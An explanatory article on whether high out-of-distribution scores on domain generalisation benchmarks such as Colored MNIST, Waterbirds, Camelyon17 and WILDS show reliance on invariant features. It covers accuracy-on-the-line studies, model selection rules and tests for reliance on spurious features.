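On benchmarks with a fixed list of categories, researchers often take a high OOD score as a sign that a model relies on invariant features, whose relation to the label is the same in every domain. The inference needs three premises:

- relying on a spurious feature lowers accuracy on the test data;
- nobody used the test domain to choose the model;
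- the model could not have reached the same score by another route.

### Accuracy on the line

In Colored MNIST, relying on colour clearly lowers the score, because a rule that follows colour falls from 85% accuracy in training to 10% on the reversed domain. With satellite images or tissue slides, nobody has a full list of the spurious features, so researchers look for indirect evidence by training many models and comparing their accuracy in distribution and out of distribution. If a shortcut helps on familiar data and hurts on new data, models that use it more should score higher in distribution and lower out of distribution.

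*Accuracy on the Line* (Miller, Taori and colleagues, 2021) made this comparison with more than 3,000 models, from nearest-neighbour classifiers to large neural networks. It converted each accuracy $a$ to $\Phi^{-1}(a)$, where $\Phi$ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution. An accuracy of 50% becomes 0, 84% becomes about 1 and 98% about 2. On this scale, OOD accuracy rose almost linearly with ID accuracy for several datasets. The table gives $R^2$, the share of the variation in OOD accuracy that a straight line accounts for.

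| Training data | Test data | $R^2$ | Models |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, small photographs in ten categories | CIFAR-10.2, a newer test set built in a similar way | 0.997 | 1,060 |
| ImageNet | ImageNet-V2 | 0.996 | 219 |
| FMoW satellite images | Later years, worst region | 0.984 | 162 |
| iWildCam, pretrained networks | New cameras | 0.881 | 66 |
| iWildCam, models trained from scratch | New cameras | 0.536 | 63 |

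The models did worse out of distribution, but by a predictable amount. On FMoW, changing a model's settings, training time or training set size moved it along the line relating in-distribution accuracy to OOD accuracy. A high OOD score there mostly indicates a better classifier of satellite images in general, and isn't evidence that the model had to give up a shortcut.

Camelyon17 was an exception, as models with 95% ID accuracy scored anywhere from about 50% to 95% at the test hospital. Averaging each model over ten runs did not remove the variation. ImageNet pretraining did not strengthen the relation between ID and OOD accuracy. Strong data augmentation made OOD accuracy vary much less, which fits the evidence that stain colour causes many of the errors.

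In *ID and OOD Performance Are Sometimes Inversely Correlated on Real-world Datasets*, Teney, Oh and colleagues (2022) took ten networks that the WILDS team had trained on Camelyon17 with different random seeds, and retrained only the last layer of each for one to ten passes through the data. Within nearly every network, the versions with higher ID accuracy had lower OOD accuracy, although their ID accuracies differed very little. To cover a wider range of ID accuracies, they also trained last layers in sets of 24, penalising layers in the same set for relying on the features in similar ways. In these sets, OOD accuracy first rose with ID accuracy and then fell.

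How a study samples its models can hide this pattern. When Teney and colleagues kept only the ordinary models trained for ten passes and plotted all ten networks together, the points formed a vertical line, with similar ID accuracies and very different OOD accuracies. A large study by Wenzel and colleagues had found the same vertical line and no inverse relations on any dataset. Teney and colleagues found inverse relations of varying strength on four of five further datasets, including Waterbirds and the preprint task from *Wild-Time*. On those two, ID and OOD accuracy peaked at different stages of training.

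Neither a positive nor a negative relation between ID and OOD accuracy is conclusive evidence of whether models rely on a shortcut. If all the models in a comparison rely equally on a shortcut and differ only in how well they recognise the object, ID and OOD accuracy will rise together, even though the shortcut lowers every model's OOD accuracy. *Accuracy on the wrong line* (Sanyal, Hu and colleagues, 2024) shows that noisy data and irrelevant features can be enough to produce a negative relation.

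### How far a spurious feature must weaken

*Are Domain Generalization Benchmarks with Accuracy on the Line Misspecified?* (Salaudeen, Chiou and colleagues, 2025) argues that accuracy on the line is a symptom of unsuitable test data. It derives necessary and sufficient conditions for a shift to reveal reliance on spurious features, and shows that accuracy on the line disappears when they hold. According to an earlier workshop paper from the same group, *On Domain Generalization Datasets as Proxy Benchmarks for Causal Representation Learning*, one such condition is that the spurious correlation reverses in the test data or its signal-to-noise ratio falls far enough.

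A small calculation illustrates "far enough". Suppose that the label $y$ is −1 or 1 with equal probability, and that a model sees two measurements:

$$x_{\text{core}} = y + \text{noise} \qquad\qquad x_{\text{spurious}} = s\,y + \text{noise}$$

The two noise terms are independent and standard normal. The strength $s$ is 1 in training, so the most accurate rule in training adds the two measurements and predicts the sign of the sum. In a domain with strength $s$, this rule has accuracy $\Phi\big((1+s)/\sqrt{2}\big)$, while a rule that uses only the core measurement has accuracy $\Phi(1)$ in every domain.

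| Strength $s$ in the test data | Core measurement only | Both measurements |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (as in training) | 84.1% | 92.1% |
| 0.5 | 84.1% | 85.6% |
| 0.2 | 84.1% | 80.2% |
| 0 | 84.1% | 76.0% |
| −1 (reversed) | 84.1% | 50.0% |

When the spurious feature loses half its strength, the model that uses it drops by 6.5 points but still beats the invariant model. The invariant model scores higher only if $s$ is below $\sqrt{2}-1$, or about 0.41. This threshold changes with the training strength, but in this set-up the spurious feature must always lose more than half its strength before the invariant model scores higher. Models that rely on a spurious correlation can therefore score highest on a benchmark even when that correlation really does change.

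Salaudeen, Chiou and colleagues call such a benchmark misspecified for testing robustness to spurious correlations. They examined datasets from DomainBed and WILDS and found accuracy on the line in most of them. Only a few met their conditions. FMoW, with an $R^2$ of 0.984, clearly shows the pattern they object to. Colored MNIST meets the condition when the reversed domain is the test domain. Waterbirds meets it through its metric, worst-group accuracy. The background always indicates the wrong label in the two minority groups, so measuring worst-group accuracy is like testing on data in which the correlation has completely reversed.

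Scores also depend on the training domains. *Target Conditioned Representation Independence (TCRI)* (2022) adds a fourth domain to Colored MNIST. When colour agreed with the label in 70% of cases in the new domain, accuracy in the worst domain remained far below the median. When colour agreed in only 20% of cases, the worst accuracy was much closer to the median. If the original reversed domain is held out for testing, colour agrees with the label in 80% of the pooled training data in the first case and 63% in the second. Shape is right 75% of the time, so colour is the better predictor during ordinary training only in the first case.

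One objection is that if correlations rarely reverse in practice, a benchmark with accuracy on the line may predict performance in deployment quite well. Stanford HAI's *Better Benchmarks for Safety-Critical AI Applications* (2025), an article about the research, partly answers this with a medical example. In a dataset of chest X-rays, many images of collapsed lungs also showed a chest tube, which doctors insert after the diagnosis. A model that relies on the tube could score well at any hospital whose records include enough treated patients, but it would miss the condition in untreated patients, who need the diagnosis most.

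### Failures hidden in the average

In *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations*, Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues (2025) searched existing test sets for such cases. They trained between 710 and 4,200 models per dataset and recorded which test examples each model classified correctly. They then used an optimiser to search for a subset of a given size on which ID and OOD accuracy had the most negative correlation, and checked the result on models not used in the search.

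The table lists the largest subsets they found with a correlation of about −0.3 or lower. VLCS combines four older collections of photographs.

| Test data | Examples | Largest subset | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chest X-rays from a new hospital system | 71,433 | 55,000 | 77% |
| CivilComments | 52,823 | 25,000 | 47% |
| Camelyon17, one held-out hospital | 146,722 | 60,000 | 41% |
| VLCS | 2,656 | 800 | 30% |
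| Camelyon17, another held-out hospital | 129,838 | 35,000 | 27% |
| Terra Incognita | 6,122 | 1,500 | 25% |
| PACS sketches | 3,929 | 250 | 6% |

On the complete test sets, the correlations were 0.86 for the X-rays, 0.89 for Terra Incognita and 0.81 for PACS. Random subsets also gave positive correlations. The images that models most often misclassified gave correlations near zero, so the search was not just collecting difficult images. On the X-rays, models that performed better overall did worse on patients with certain conditions, including some that affect the lining of the lungs.

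The Camelyon17 results don't apply directly to the usual benchmark because the two held-out hospitals must be different from the usual validation and test hospitals. They have far more patches than the usual two, which have 34,904 and 85,054.

The shares in the table can also exaggerate how many examples a shortcut affects, because a correlation doesn't depend on the size of the effect. Suppose every model classifies 900 of 1,000 images correctly. On the other 100, a model with 80% ID accuracy gets 60 right and a model with 90% ID accuracy gets 40 right. Accuracy on the whole set falls only from 96% to 94%. If other models follow the same pattern, the correlation is strongly negative, although nine in ten images don't contribute to it.

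Wrong labels could also contribute. In a two-class task, a better model is more likely to disagree with a wrong label, so its measured accuracy on mislabelled examples falls. But image-text models that Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues tested without further training had correlations of at least 0.62 on the selected images. Wrong labels are unlikely to be the main cause, because they should have affected those models in the same way. The comparison is imperfect because the image-text models may have been trained on some of these public datasets, and neither set of images was clearly in-distribution for them.

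Wenzel and colleagues instead treat a correlation as non-spurious if it holds across the test data as a whole. That is reasonable for someone who cares only about average accuracy on similar data. Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues reply that such a correlation can still harm the people or cases for which it fails, and that average accuracy hides this.

### Choosing the model

Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz consider a domain generalisation method incomplete unless it specifies how to choose its hyperparameters. Each of DomainBed's three rules depends on a different assumption:

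- Choosing by accuracy on held-out data from the training domains assumes that the test data resemble the training data.
- Leaving out each training domain in turn assumes that training and test domains are samples from one larger population of domains.
- Choosing by accuracy on the test domain requires labelled data that a real user would not have. To limit this advantage, they allow each method only 20 choices of hyperparameters and no early stopping.

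On Colored MNIST, these rules can select different models. The next table gives the accuracy that each rule would use to compare a model that follows colour with one that follows shape, with the reversed domain as the test domain.

| Selection rule | Colour model | Shape model | Preferred model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Held-out data from the training domains | 85% | 75% | Colour |
| Each training domain left out in turn | 85% | 75% | Colour |
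| Test domain | 10% | 75% | Shape |

Only the rule that uses test-domain data favours models that rely on shape. A method could produce an excellent invariant model among its 20 candidates, and neither of the other two rules would select it.

Colored MNIST has only two training domains, so when one is left out, each trial model trains on just the other. IRM then has no second domain to compare it with, and the trial can't show whether IRM's penalty is useful.

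When the reversed domain is one of the two training domains, a trial model that learns to predict labels from colour in the ordinary domain scores 10% on the reversed one. A trial model that learns the opposite rule from the reversed domain scores 20% on the ordinary one if colour and label disagree in 20% of cases there. The average is 15%, whereas a model that had learned nothing would score about 50%. This way of choosing hyperparameters can therefore favour ones that prevent the model from learning.

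This probably explains most of the difference between IRM's two scores on the reversed domain, 66.9% when Ye and colleagues selected models by test accuracy and 10.2% when they did not. ERM reached only 29.9% with the same access to test accuracy, so IRM's penalty had produced better models, but selecting by training-domain scores missed them.

ERM scores 29.9%, well above the 10% that a model relying only on colour would score. Selecting models on the test domain may have favoured networks that had learned the colour rule less completely, since even random guessing scores 50%.

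WILDS avoids both extremes by using separate validation domains, but this works only if the shortcut also fails in those domains. On Colored MNIST, if colour and label disagreed on 30% of validation images, a model that used shape would score 75% and one that used colour would score 70%, so validation would favour shape. If they disagreed on only 20%, the model that used colour would score 80% and be chosen instead.

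### Other routes to the same score

A model can also score well because data augmentation or pretraining supplied the relevant knowledge. Stain colour jitter trains a network to ignore colour changes in tissue slides, and the web images used for pretraining may include the style held out in DomainNet. Yu and colleagues point out that the usual definition of domain generalisation does not mention pretrained weights. The resulting models may be useful and even invariant, but a high score is then no evidence that the method found the invariant features by comparing the training domains.

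Sometimes the domains don't contain enough information for a model to learn the invariant features. In the setting that Zhou and colleagues analyse, domains that don't differ in their spurious features can make the invariant features impossible to identify, even with unlimited data. In one version of this setting, halving the difference between domains quadruples the amount of data needed. Their result about problems that no fast algorithm can solve is much less relevant to these benchmarks, because it applies only to specially constructed data.

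Zhou and colleagues recommend measuring the diversity of the domains before blaming an algorithm for failing. For each feature, they calculate the correlation with the label in every domain and subtract the lowest value from the highest. Their practical measure of diversity is the median of these differences over all features. For colour in Colored MNIST, the correlations are 0.6 and 0.8 in the two training domains, a difference of 0.2. The median can mislead when a model has many features. If the correlations of only a tenth of them vary between domains, the median will be close to zero, even if the model relies mainly on that tenth.

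### Testing reliance directly

One can test whether a model relies on a known feature by changing only that feature in an image. IRM scores 66.9% on Colored MNIST, about eight points below the 75% that a perfect shape rule would score, and at least two explanations fit that result. The network might recognise every digit but follow the colour in one of every eight images where colour and shape conflict, or it might ignore colour completely and mistake 16% of the digits for the other class. Changing only the colour would distinguish these cases, because predictions would change only in the first.

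Swapping red and green in every test image would distinguish these explanations. The network that sometimes follows colour would change its prediction on about one image in eight, while the one that ignores colour would never change its prediction. The original training accuracy of 70.8% lies between the 76% and 67% that the two explanations imply, so the real network probably had some of both faults.

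A related test is to remove a feature from the images. *A Whac-a-Mole Dilemma* (2023) cites COVID-19 diagnosis models that became much less accurate when researchers removed cues such as hospital tags. But removing a feature can also make an image look unfamiliar, which may cause errors on its own. On Waterbirds, even networks trained only on birds against a grey background did badly on some ordinary backgrounds. Swapping one familiar value of a feature for another, such as red for green, reduces this problem.

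Both tests require someone to know which feature to change. *A Whac-a-Mole Dilemma* points out that most research assumes a single shortcut, and that Waterbirds tests only for reliance on the background. A model that passes a background swap may still rely on something else, such as the cut-out edge of the pasted bird.

Researchers can also train a simple classifier, called a probe, to predict the hospital or background from the network's internal features. A successful probe shows that the information is present, but the network may make little use of it, as last-layer retraining showed for the birds in Waterbirds. If the probe fails, the information may still be there in a form that a simple classifier can't detect. A probe is therefore most useful together with a swap test, which measures the effect on the network's answer.

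In *Failure Modes of Domain Generalization Algorithms*, Galstyan, Harutyunyan and colleagues (2022) propose splitting a model's error into components, because the usual evaluation doesn't show how much different factors contribute to poor performance.

The table applies the three premises to each benchmark. It covers three WILDS datasets besides Camelyon17 because the collection has more than one kind of shift.

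| Benchmark | What a high score supports | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Colored MNIST, reversed test domain | The model mostly follows shape when colour conflicts with it | Whether the method could find that model without looking at the test domain, and whether it would work with several unknown shortcuts |
| Waterbirds, worst group | The background rarely overrides the bird in the model's answer | Whether the bird features came from ImageNet, and whether the model uses shortcuts other than the background |
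| Camelyon17 | The model recognises tumours despite one hospital's unfamiliar stain | Whether it would do so at other hospitals or with another random seed, and whether it would use the hospital as a cue if that helped predict the label in training |
| FMoW and iWildCam | The model is a better classifier, and the improvement carries over to later years or new cameras | Whether it relies on spurious features that remain useful in the test data |
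| CivilComments, worst group | The model makes fewer errors on the group of comments it finds hardest | Whether it treats mentions of identity differently, or has only become better at recognising toxic comments in general |
| DomainNet | The model recognises objects in the held-out styles | Whether it learned to do so from the training styles or had already seen the test style in pretraining |
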